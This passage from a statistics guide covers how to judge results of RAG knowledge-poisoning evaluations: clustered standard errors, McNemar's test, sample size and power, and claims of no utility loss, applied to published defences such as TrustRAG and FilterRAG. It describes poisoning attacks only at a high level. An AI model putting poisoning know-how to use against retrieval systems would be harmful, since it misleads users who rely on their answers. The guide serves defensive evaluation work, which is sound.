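SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster. A pair adds a positive amount if both scores are above the mean or both are below it, and a negative amount otherwise. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they always have the same outcome, each cluster counts as a single observation.

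When questions come in clusters of ten, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same cluster. For an ASR of 10%, the standard error would rise from 3.0 to 4.1 percentage points with a correlation of 0.1, and to 9.5 points with a correlation of 1. An evaluator can calculate the clustered standard error from the number of successes in each batch. In the invented example with 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 0, 1 and 1 successes, it is 2.8 points, slightly below the ordinary 3.0, so the example shows no sign of clustering. If two batches had five successes each and the rest had none, the ASR would still be 10%, but the clustered standard error would be 6.3 points.

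### Why ten clusters are few

Miller measured the effect of clustering on standard errors in three ordinary language-model tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the unclustered one for RACE-H, a reading test with 1,045 clusters, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. For DROP, another reading test with 588 clusters, it was 3.05 times the unclustered one.

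A PoisonedRAG test has only ten clusters, so its clustered standard error depends on ten batch scores. A standard deviation estimated from ten values can easily be 45% too low or too high. The factor of 1.96 is too small because it doesn't account for this uncertainty. The usual correction is to replace it with 2.26, the value from the t-distribution for ten clusters.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. In small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached the right coverage, and methods that ignored the clusters, including Wilson, also failed. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every test size. However, their simulation assumed strong clustering, with settings that imply an average correlation of about 0.6 between two questions in the same cluster.

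The correlation in RAG tests may be much lower. The collections contain millions of passages, and each poisoned passage starts with the question it targets, so questions on different subjects should rarely retrieve each other's poison. Dahal and Xiong's results give limited evidence on this. They tested adapted versions of three defences on HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question, and measured how much each defence reduced the ASR. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of ten questions. The table compares these with normal intervals calculated here from the published counts as if all questions were independent.

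| Defence | Reduction in ASR | Interval from whole groups | Interval if questions are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword aggregation, from RobustRAG | 0 points | −10 to 9 | −11 to 11 |
| Warning in the prompt | −12 points | −21 to −4 | −22 to −2 |
| TrustRAG | 0 points | −12 to 13 | −12 to 12 |

Strong clustering should make the group intervals clearly wider, but they are about as wide or slightly narrower. This is only weak evidence against strong clustering, because resampling only ten groups tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The figures are also for the difference between a defended and an undefended system, where effects that raise or lower both rates in a batch partly cancel out, so a single ASR could show more clustering. Authors could show whether their own results are clustered by publishing the number of successes in each batch.

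### TrustRAG's 1% and 2%

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with different numbers of poisoned passages per question. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, they report an attack success rate of 9% for one poisoned passage, 1% for two, three or four, and 2% for five. Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists 100 questions for this evaluation, so the difference between 1% and 2% is almost certainly one question.

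The Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.4% for one success and 0.6% to 7.0% for two, so these results do not show that five poisoned passages are harder for TrustRAG to handle than four. Zhou and colleagues describe an ASR of 1% with GPT-4o as "near-zero", but the true rate could plausibly be 5%. The evidence that TrustRAG lowers the ASR is much stronger. Without a defence, five poisoned passages gave an ASR of 98% with Llama, with an interval of 93.0% to 99.4%, and sampling error cannot plausibly explain the difference between that and the rate with TrustRAG.

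### FilterRAG's gap of 0.2%

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents two filters. FilterRAG has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage, then measures how densely words related to the question and that answer occur in the passage. It removes passages where the density is too high. ML-FilterRAG combines this measure with others in a trained classifier. The paper's conclusion states that performance differs from the original RAG system's by at most 0.2%.

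The comparison is with an undefended system that is not under attack, so the claim is about how much performance the filters restore, not whether they beat another defence. Edemacu and colleagues used 100 target questions per dataset, in ten batches of ten, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points equals a fifth of a question.

One yes-or-no result for each of 100 questions would give a whole-number percentage, but some of the published rates are not whole numbers. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, for example, the ASR is 8.2% for FilterRAG and 8.0% for the unattacked system, whose replies may contain the attacker's answer by chance. The paper does not explain the fractions. Several answers per question could produce them, but the test would still have only 100 questions, and the standard error for new questions could be as high as 2.7 points, more than ten times the claimed gap of 0.2 points.

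The paper's tables also contain much larger gaps. In the same HotpotQA test, accuracy is 91.3% for the unattacked system and 88.1% for FilterRAG, a difference of 3.2 points. With Llama 3 on MS-MARCO, a collection of web passages, FilterRAG's ASR is 12 points higher than the unattacked system's and its accuracy is about 16 points lower. The 0.2-point figure fits a few of the best results, such as ML-FilterRAG's accuracy with GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, which is 84.9% compared with 85.1%. Even there, 100 questions are too few to show that the filter lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, because the Wilson interval for 85 correct answers out of 100 runs from 76.7% to 90.7%.

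## When is a gap between two defences larger than chance?

In an invented example, an evaluator tests two defences on the same 100 target questions. The attack succeeds on 14 questions against defence A and on 10 against defence B, so B leads by four points. The questions came in ten batches of ten, with these numbers of successful attacks:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
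|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A − B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Whether chance could explain the four-point gap depends on the standard error of the difference. An evaluator can calculate it from the two rates alone, from the batch scores or from the results on individual questions.

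### Using only the two rates

If the two tests were independent, the variances of the two rates would add up, so that

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(3.47² + 3.00²) = 4.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore 4 ± 9.0 points, or −5.0 to 13.0. B could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points worse than A to 13 points better.

Researchers often also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two defences had the same true ASR. Here it is 0.38. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which for this method happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. A p-value of 0.38 doesn't show that the two defences are equally good, since the interval also contains gaps that would matter to an operator.

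Miller gives this unpaired formula for comparing reports that used different questions. Bowyer and colleagues find that its intervals are too narrow in small tests and suggest a Bayesian alternative. The evaluator draws many pairs of values from the beta distributions for the two ASRs and counts how often B's value is lower. In the example, the probability that B is the better defence is about 80%, up from 50% before the test.

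### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Readers often compare two defences by checking whether their error bars overlap, which can miss a real difference. The check gives the right answer in the example, where the Wilson intervals (8.5% to 22.1% for A and 5.5% to 17.4% for B) overlap and the gap is not significant.

Suppose both rates have the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

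If two defences have ASRs of 22% and 10% on 100 questions, their Wilson intervals are 15.0% to 31.1% and 5.5% to 17.4%, which overlap by more than two points. However, the unpaired interval for the difference, 12 ± 10.0 points, excludes zero.

If the normal confidence intervals for two defences do not overlap, the gap between them is significant, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

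### Why pairing usually helps

The unpaired formula ignores the fact that both defences faced the same questions. Some questions are easy for the attack whatever the defence, perhaps because the model knows little about the subject. A sample with many such questions raises both ASRs and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by taking the difference on each question first. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

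√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two defences' results across questions. With r = 0, it reduces to the unpaired formula. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own worked example has these values and puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated language models. Two defences could still fail on different questions, for example if one removes passages that resemble each other and the other removes improbable text. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a negative correlation would make the paired interval wider than the unpaired one.

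### A paired t-test on the batches

An evaluator who has only the batch scores can run a paired t-test on the last row of the table above:

1. The mean of the ten differences is 0.4 questions per batch, or 4 points.
2. Their standard deviation is 1.07 questions.
3. The standard error of the mean is 1.07 ÷ √10 = 0.34 questions, or 3.4 points.
4. The test statistic is t = 0.4 ÷ 0.34 = 1.18.

With ten differences, the test has nine degrees of freedom, and t would have to exceed 2.26 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.27. The 95% interval is 4 ± 7.7 points, which is narrower than the unpaired ± 9.0 but still extends well below zero.

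The test uses one number per batch, so it remains valid even if questions within a batch influence each other. It assumes that the batches are independent and that their differences are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with ten whole numbers.

### McNemar's test on the questions

The results on individual questions contain more information. Suppose they are as follows:

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
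|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds against A** | 8 | 6 |
| **Attack fails against A** | 2 | 84 |

The attack has the same outcome against both defences on 92 questions. On the other eight, called discordant questions, it succeeds against one defence and fails against the other. B stops the attack on six of these and A on two, which accounts for the whole gap of four.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant questions. If the defences had the same true ASR, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often eight tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to two. The probability of two or fewer heads is

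(1 + 8 + 28) ÷ 2⁸ = 37 ÷ 256 = 0.145,

and doubling it to include the opposite outcome gives p = 0.29. A split of six to two is therefore quite ordinary for a fair coin.

Questions on which both defences fail, or both succeed, don't show which is better, however many there are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on correcting formal specifications, explains the test with a hypothetical comparison on 20 tasks. One method succeeds on eight tasks where the other fails, and fails on one where the other succeeds. The remaining 11 tasks don't affect the p-value, which is exactly 20 ÷ 512, or about 0.039. Even 20 tasks can therefore be enough to establish a gap when it is very large, in this case 35 points.

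The discordant questions also give a paired interval. If b questions favour one defence and c favour the other, out of n, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

For six against two, the standard error is 2.8 points, which gives an interval of 4 ± 5.5 points. The correlation between the two defences in this example is 0.63, so pairing reduces the standard error by almost 40%, from 4.6 points to 2.8.

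### Repeated answers and related questions

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per question for each defence. With several runs per question, one solution is to average them and apply Miller's paired formula to the differences between the two defences' averages. Another is to take a majority vote and use McNemar's test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up facts and calculate with them, counts a question as correct if at least two of three runs were correct, then applies McNemar's test to its 268 questions. A majority vote slightly changes what the test measures, because an attack that succeeds in two of five runs counts the same as one that never succeeds.

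Both defences should also be tested on the same poisoned passages. Otherwise, some questions will be discordant only because the attack generated more effective passages for one defence than for the other.

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent, which may not hold when the questions in a batch share one poisoned collection. A paired bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling whole batches, keeping both defences' results on every question, and recalculating the gap each time. In the example, the middle 95% of the gaps run from −2 to 10 points. The paired t-test on the same batches gave an interval of −3.7 to 11.7 points and is the safer choice here, because a bootstrap over only ten batches tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

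| Method | What the evaluator needs | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Two rates | −5.0 to 13.0 | 0.38 |
| Paired t-test | Batch scores | −3.7 to 11.7 | 0.27 |
| Bootstrap over batches | Batch scores | −2 to 10 | – |
| Paired, by question | Result on each question | −1.5 to 9.5 | 0.16 |
| McNemar's exact test | Result on each question | – | 0.29 |

All five methods are inconclusive about which defence is better. An evaluator should choose a method before seeing the results, because the choice could change the conclusion in a more borderline case.

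### Three versions of McNemar's test

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the exact test with several alternatives. The asymptotic version replaces the coin-toss calculation with a normal approximation. It divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum, so counts of six and two give z = 4 ÷ √8 = 1.41. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. The p-values below use the paper's formulas.

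| Discordant questions | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 2 | 0.289 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 against 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test would find a difference where none exists, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. For a test at the 5% level, this rate should be at most 5%, but ideally not far below it, because a stricter test misses more real differences. With 65 to 100 pairs, the average rate was 2.6% for the exact test, 4.2% for the mid-p test and 4.8% for the asymptotic test. The asymptotic test exceeded 5% in about half of these scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.4%. The mid-p test stayed below 5% throughout.

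They recommend the mid-p test, accept the asymptotic test where small violations are tolerable, and advise against ever reporting the exact test. The argument for the exact test is that only it guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. The choice matters mainly when few questions are discordant, which is often the case with strong defences. If four questions favour one defence and none favour the other, the difference is significant under the asymptotic test but not under the other two. The calculations below use the exact test unless otherwise stated.

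### What two published rates can show

Most papers publish only the two ASRs, without the discordant counts, but a reader can still calculate the smallest and largest p-values consistent with those ASRs.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 14 questions against A, on 10 against B, and on c questions against both. The discordant counts are then 14 − c and 10 − c. Their difference is always four, but their sum depends on c:

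- If all of B's failures are also failures of A, then c = 10 and the split is four against zero. This is the smallest possible number of discordant questions, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.
- If the two defences fail on entirely different questions, then c = 0 and the split is 14 against 10. This is the largest possible number, and the p-value is 0.54.

Every other overlap gives a p-value in between, because each extra pair of opposing discordant questions adds noise without changing the gap. A lead of 14 to 10 on 100 questions can therefore never be significant under the exact test. The same calculation for two larger gaps shows the other possible outcomes:

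| ASRs on 100 questions | Smallest p-value | Largest p-value | Conclusion from the rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% and 10% | 0.125 (4 against 0) | 0.54 (14 against 10) | Not significant |
| 12% and 4% | 0.008 (8 against 0) | 0.077 (12 against 4) | Depends on the overlap |
| 20% and 5% | 0.00006 (15 against 0) | 0.004 (20 against 5) | Significant |

When two defences fail on 12% and 4% of 100 questions, the gap is significant if both fail on at least two of the same questions. Checking this requires each defence's results on individual questions.

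Batch scores narrow the range of possible p-values. In batch 6 of the example, the attack succeeded twice against A and never against B, so both of those questions must be discordant. Adding the smallest possible counts for each batch gives at least six discordant questions in one direction and two in the other. The p-value must then lie between 0.29 and 0.54, instead of between 0.125 and 0.54.

If every discordant question favours the same defence, a lead of five questions gives p = 0.063 in the exact test and a lead of six gives p = 0.031. A gap of fewer than six questions therefore cannot reach the two-sided 5% level, however many questions the test set has. Six questions is a gap of six percentage points on a set of 100 and 12 points on a set of 50. A lead of six is enough only if no question favours the other defence. The minimum lead is five questions for the mid-p test and four for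 the asymptotic test.

The minimum net gain for significance is also five in a one-sided exact test, which tests for improvement in one direction only and halves the p-value. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), applies this rule to attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. With 72 poisoned questions, an attack that adapts to the defence needs a net gain of at least five successes to reach significance. A one-sided test is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results. Researchers who pick the leading defence from a table and then test whether it leads need a two-sided test.

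These bounds settle some of the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues published for TrustRAG, assuming one answer to each of 100 independent questions. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG's ASR of 9% against TrustRAG's 11% gives a p-value between 0.5 and 0.82, so the data don't support ranking one above the other. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's 13% against RobustRAG's 27% gives a p-value of at most 0.038, so the difference is significant however many failures the two defences share. TrustRAG's lead over AstuteRAG on the same dataset, 13% against 24%, gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.099, so it may or may not be significant. It would be significant if AstuteRAG also failed on at least six of the 13 questions that TrustRAG failed. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about three, which is too few for significance.

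### Successes that a defence prevents and introduces

Dahal and Xiong apply paired methods to published types of defence. They save the system's answer to each question with and without the defence, using the same retrieved passages, and sort the discordant questions into two groups: successes prevented, where the attack works only without the defence, and successes introduced, where it works only with the defence. The net reduction in ASR is the number prevented minus the number introduced, as a share of all questions.

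The table adds these counts, and results for Natural Questions, to the HotpotQA reductions from the previous section. It covers the same three adapted defences, again with 100 questions per dataset and one poisoned passage per question. The model is Llama 3 8B, and success is measured by substring matching.

| Dataset and defence | ASR without and with defence | Prevented | Introduced | Net reduction (95% interval) | p-value |
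|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, keyword | 60%, 60% | 15 | 15 | 0 (−10 to 9) | 1.000 |
| HotpotQA, warning | 60%, 72% | 7 | 19 | −12 (−21 to −4) | 0.029 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60%, 60% | 20 | 20 | 0 (−12 to 13) | 1.000 |
| Natural Questions, keyword | 64%, 42% | 22 to 32 | 0 to 10 | 22 (15 to 28) | < 0.001 |
| Natural Questions, warning | 64%, 70% | 7 | 13 | −6 (−14 to 1) | 0.263 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 64%, 46% | 25 | 7 | 18 (10 to 26) | 0.002 |

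The prevented and introduced counts for Natural Questions are reconstructed from the net reductions and p-values. Dahal and Xiong's p-value for the warning on HotpotQA matches McNemar's exact test for 7 against 19. For TrustRAG on Natural Questions, 25 against 7 is the only split with a difference of 18 and an exact p-value that rounds to 0.002. The keyword method's p-value is given only as "below 0.001", so its counts can only be narrowed to a range.

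TrustRAG's net reduction on HotpotQA was zero, but it changed two in five outcomes, preventing 20 attack successes and introducing 20 others. Many of the introduced successes are replies that mention the attacker's answer without endorsing it, so the net reduction depends on the scorer. Because so many outcomes changed in both directions, the correlation between the defended and undefended results is only 0.17, and pairing lowers the standard error only from 6.9 to 6.3 points.

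An interval of −12 to 13 also includes effects large enough to be useful. Dahal and Xiong repeated the HotpotQA test with two other ways of encoding the passages for retrieval. TrustRAG prevented 21 successful attacks each time but introduced 10 in one test and 12 in the other, for net reductions of 11 and 9 points. McNemar's exact test gives p-values of 0.07 and 0.16 for these splits. The original zero is therefore weak evidence that TrustRAG has no effect against a single poisoned passage on this dataset. With five poisoned passages per question, TrustRAG prevented 65 successful attacks and introduced one, so 100 questions were more than enough to detect an effect.

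### Two effective defences with no clear winner

On Natural Questions, both the keyword method and TrustRAG clearly beat having no defence. Their net reductions of 22 and 18 points are several times larger than the standard errors, and both intervals lie well above zero. The keyword method's larger reduction and smaller p-value are not enough to show that it is better than TrustRAG.

Ranking the two defences requires comparing them directly. Both reductions are measured from the same undefended ASR of 64%, which cancels out and leaves an ASR of 46% for TrustRAG and 42% for the keyword method. The unpaired interval for this gap is 4 ± 13.7 points. Pairing could narrow it, but the exact p-value lies between 0.125 and 0.75 however much the two defences' failures overlap. The test's 100 questions were enough to detect drops of around 20 points, but far too few to show whether a four-point gap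 is larger than chance.

It is also a mistake to conclude that one defence is better than another because only the first is significantly better than no defence. Suppose the first prevents 20 attack successes and introduces 8, while the second prevents 19 and introduces 9. McNemar's test against no defence gives p = 0.036 for the first and p = 0.087 for the second. But their ASRs differ by only two questions out of 100, which is not significant under any version of the test.

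### Evaluations that test their gaps

Some evaluations report significance tests. In *DRBENCHER*, Claude Opus 4.6 answers 20.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini Flash 18.4%. McNemar's test gives p = 0.243 for this gap, and the paper describes it as not statistically significant. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scores 10.6%, has a p-value below 0.001.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) marks statistical significance next to its ASRs. Its defence, SDAG, prevents the language model from relating words in different retrieved documents as it processes them, so a poisoned document cannot affect how the model reads the genuine ones. The paper uses 1,000 questions per dataset and a paired t-test at the 5% level. A paired t-test on individual results is nearly equivalent to the asymptotic version of McNemar's test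 with that many questions. With 100 questions, it would share that version's weakness of treating a split of four against zero as significant.

Dekel and colleagues find many large, significant differences. With Llama 8B and one poisoned document among five on Natural Questions, for example, SDAG has an ASR of 17% and RAGDefender 33%. The significance marks are most informative for smaller gaps. With three poisoned documents among ten on Natural Questions, adding SDAG to RAGDefender lowers the ASR from 20% to 14%, which is a significant improvement. With two poisoned documents among five on HotpotQA, the same addition lowers the ASR from 32% to 28%, which is not significant. An unpaired calculation from these two rates gives a difference of 4 ± 4.0 points, so a four-point gap is borderline even with 1,000 questions.

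## How many questions would settle a gap of a few points?

Suppose the attack succeeds against defence A but not B on 7% of the questions in a pool, and against B but not A on 3%. B is then better by four points, and the defences have different outcomes on 10% of the questions (the discordant ones). An evaluator who draws 100 questions from the pool and applies McNemar's exact test has about a 15% chance of getting a significant result.

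This probability is the power of the test, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap a test would detect with that probability.

### The sample-size formula

Let g be the true gap and d the share of discordant questions. For small gaps, the paired standard error from the previous section is about √(d ÷ n), where n is the number of questions.

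The observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

g = 2.80 × √(d ÷ n), or n = 7.85 × d ÷ g².

If 10% of questions are discordant, settling a four-point gap takes n = 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 490 questions. The table gives rounded results for other cases.

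| True gap | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |
| 4 points | 250 | 490 | 980 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to settle it. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) use the same formula in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* to plan comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it. They trace the formula to Olli Miettinen's 1968 work on matched pairs.

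The formula assumes a normal approximation. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version of McNemar's test needs at most about three more pairs than the asymptotic version, while the exact test has considerably less power. In the four-point example, the exact test would need a few dozen more questions than the 490. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which studies how to tell whether a model saw test questions during training, reports that the textbook formula was inaccurate in that setting at the sample sizes the formula prescribed.

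A simulation avoids the approximation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends choosing a plausible gap and discordant share, generating thousands of artificial test sets from them, and counting how often the planned test finds a significant gap in the right direction.

### What 100 questions can detect

With 100 questions, the minimum detectable effect is 8.9 points if 10% of the questions are discordant and 12.5 points if 20% are. A smaller observed gap can still be significant. With 10% discordant questions, an observed gap of seven points is significant under the asymptotic test, but a test with 100 questions would miss a true gap of seven points about 40% of the time.

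Zhuang and colleagues tested five separate sets of 100 questions, which together lower the smallest detectable gap to 4.0 points at 10% discordance. Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on 1,000 questions per dataset, enough to detect a gap of 2.8 points at 10% discordance and 4.0 points at 20%.

Strong defences are even harder to compare, because the gaps between them can be smaller than one point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of common safety test sets to detect a drop in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 15% for a set of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. An unpaired, two-sided comparison with 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts for each model. Pairing could reduce this to about 1,570 if the same model did better on every prompt where their results differed.

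Low power is an old problem in language-processing research. Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, and estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test could detect. For the three smallest tests, this minimum was larger than the average improvement papers had claimed. On WNLI, which has 147 items, papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of 5.3 points or more.

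### Choosing the discordant share in advance

An evaluator has to estimate the discordant share before running the test. It can't be smaller than the gap. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a medical statistics paper, gives as its upper limit the value for two unrelated results:

p_A + p_B − 2 × p_A × p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the two ASRs. The discordant share could exceed this limit only if the defences tended to fail on different questions. For ASRs of 14% and 10%, the share lies between 4% and 21%, so a four-point gap needs between about 200 and 1,040 questions. TrustRAG and the keyword method had ASRs of 46% and 42% in Dahal and Xiong's test on Natural Questions. For those rates, the upper limit is 49%, and the number of questions needed could reach 2,400. A gap between two weak defences can therefore take many more questions to settle than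 an equal gap between two strong ones.

A pilot test narrows the range only roughly. If eight of 100 pilot questions are discordant, the formula gives 390 questions for a four-point gap. But the Wilson interval for the discordant share runs from 4% to 15%, and at 15% the evaluator would need about 740. Zhuang and colleagues recommend fixing an assumed share in advance, then recalculating the detectable gap if the upper Wilson limit for the observed share is higher than the assumed share. They could not do this for their own tests because they had not kept the results for individual questions.

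The evaluator should plan for the smallest gap that would matter to an operator. Card and colleagues explain that putting the observed gap into the formula after the test only restates the p-value. They also warn against adding questions until the gap becomes significant, since anyone who continues long enough will get a significant result by chance.

### More runs or more questions?

Miller extends the formula to repeated answers. If the evaluator collects K answers per question for each defence, then

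n = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ K) ÷ g².

The first term, ω², is the variance across questions of the difference between the two defences' success probabilities. The other two terms come from random variation in the answers, and only they shrink when the questions are repeated.

In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and the answers have no random variation. Detecting a gap of three points then takes about 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. In another, a test has 198 questions and σ_A² and σ_B² are 1/6 each. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The value of 1/9 comes from the worked example whose variance reduction conflicts with Miller's own formula. With the correct 1/12, the first example needs about 730 questions, and the detectable gap in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8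 points.)

Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per defence. Under Miller's assumptions, collecting the same number of answers from 1,980 questions, one each, would lower the detectable gap to 4.2 points, while even unlimited answers to the original 198 questions could not bring it below 6.6.

Answers from RAG systems under attack may be less random than in this example, which would make repeating each question less useful. The next table gives an illustrative calculation for 500 answers per defence. It assumes that 10% of questions are discordant when each defence answers once, with a variance of 0.06 from the questions and 0.04 from the answers.

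| Questions | Answers per question | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7.3 points |
| 250 | 2 | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4.0 points |

If adding a question takes no more resources than generating another answer to an existing question, the evaluator should always add questions. Zhang and colleagues ran their benchmark five times on 100 questions, and the same number of answers could have covered 500 questions once. New questions come with new poisoned passages, so they also average out some of the randomness in the attack.

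Repetition makes sense when a new question is expensive, for example because someone must check its wrong answer by hand or because the attack needs hours to optimise its passages. If preparing a question costs c times as much as obtaining one answer from each defence, the most efficient number of answers per question is

K = √(c × (σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ ω²).

With the variances in the table and c = 20, the optimal number of answers per question is 3.7, or about four. With c = 1 it is less than one, so a single answer is best. More runs are also the right choice when no more questions exist, or when the evaluator only wants to know about a fixed list of questions.

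The money could also go towards a more consistent scorer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changes a model's behaviour, using another language model to label the replies. The labelling model's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so Kaplan concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer. This applies to random scoring errors, not to mistakes the scorer makes every time.

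### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Since McNemar's exact test requires a gap of at least six points on 100 questions, every significant result in the right direction overstates a true gap of four. In the example that opened this section, the average significant gap is 8.8 points, more than twice the true value. This is an exact calculation over all possible results, and anyone can check it by simulation:

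1. Draw 100 questions, each with a 7% chance of favouring B, a 3% chance of favouring A and a 90% chance of favouring neither.
2. Apply McNemar's exact test and record the gap if it is significant.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times and average the recorded gaps.

With 490 questions, the statistically significant gaps would average about 4.5 points. This would barely exaggerate the true gap, because most results would be significant, including many that fall below it.

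In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Type S errors are very rare in the four-point example, but if the true gap were one point and 10% of questions were still discordant, about one in six significant results would favour the worse defence.

Card and colleagues give a similar example in which the true gap is two points and the systems disagree on 10% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and statistically significant gaps average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

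*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* cautions that this factor overstates the effect of selecting significant results. The factor averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so it exceeds 1 even without selection. At 10% power, it is about 3.5 for significant results and 1.4 for all results. The correction is small in the four-point example because the average size of all gaps is about 4.3 points.

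Such shrinkage probably occurred in Kaplan's study. In a preliminary test, training on harmful advice lowered the rate of acceptable answers on one kind of question by about 18 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 30. Kaplan chose that kind of question for further study because the effect was large, then wrote new questions and measured a drop of 12 points.

If a new defence leads by eight points on 100 questions, its lead will probably be smaller on a new set of questions, particularly if the paper highlights the result because it was statistically significant.

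### Claims that a defence costs no utility

Authors often want to show that their defence leaves the system's accuracy unchanged. A non-significant drop does not establish this.

In an invented example, a RAG system that is not under attack answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without a defence and 66 with one. It gets seven questions right only without the defence and three only with it, and these ten discordant questions give an exact p-value of 0.34. The 90% interval for the drop in accuracy runs from −1.2 to 9.2 points, so the defence could plausibly lower accuracy by nine points, even though a paper might report that it has no significant effect on utility.

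*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on how AI systems' stored memories change between models, treats a similar result more carefully. On 172 items, its measure of change differed by 0.009 between two versions of a method, which was not statistically significant. The paper estimates that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more, and that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. It concludes that the data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect.

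To support a claim of no loss, the evaluator first has to choose a margin, which is the largest loss that would still be acceptable. Two tests then apply:

- A non-inferiority test asks whether the loss is smaller than the margin. At the 5% level, the defence passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss lies below the margin.
- An equivalence test asks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. The defence passes if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

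The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on each side it checks. Non-inferiority is usually enough for a claim about utility, since nobody would object to a defence that raised accuracy.

With 100 paired questions and 10% discordance, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 3.2 = 5.2 points to each side. Even if the two accuracies come out exactly equal, the test can only show that they are within about five points of each other. With 20% discordance, the limit is 7.4 points.

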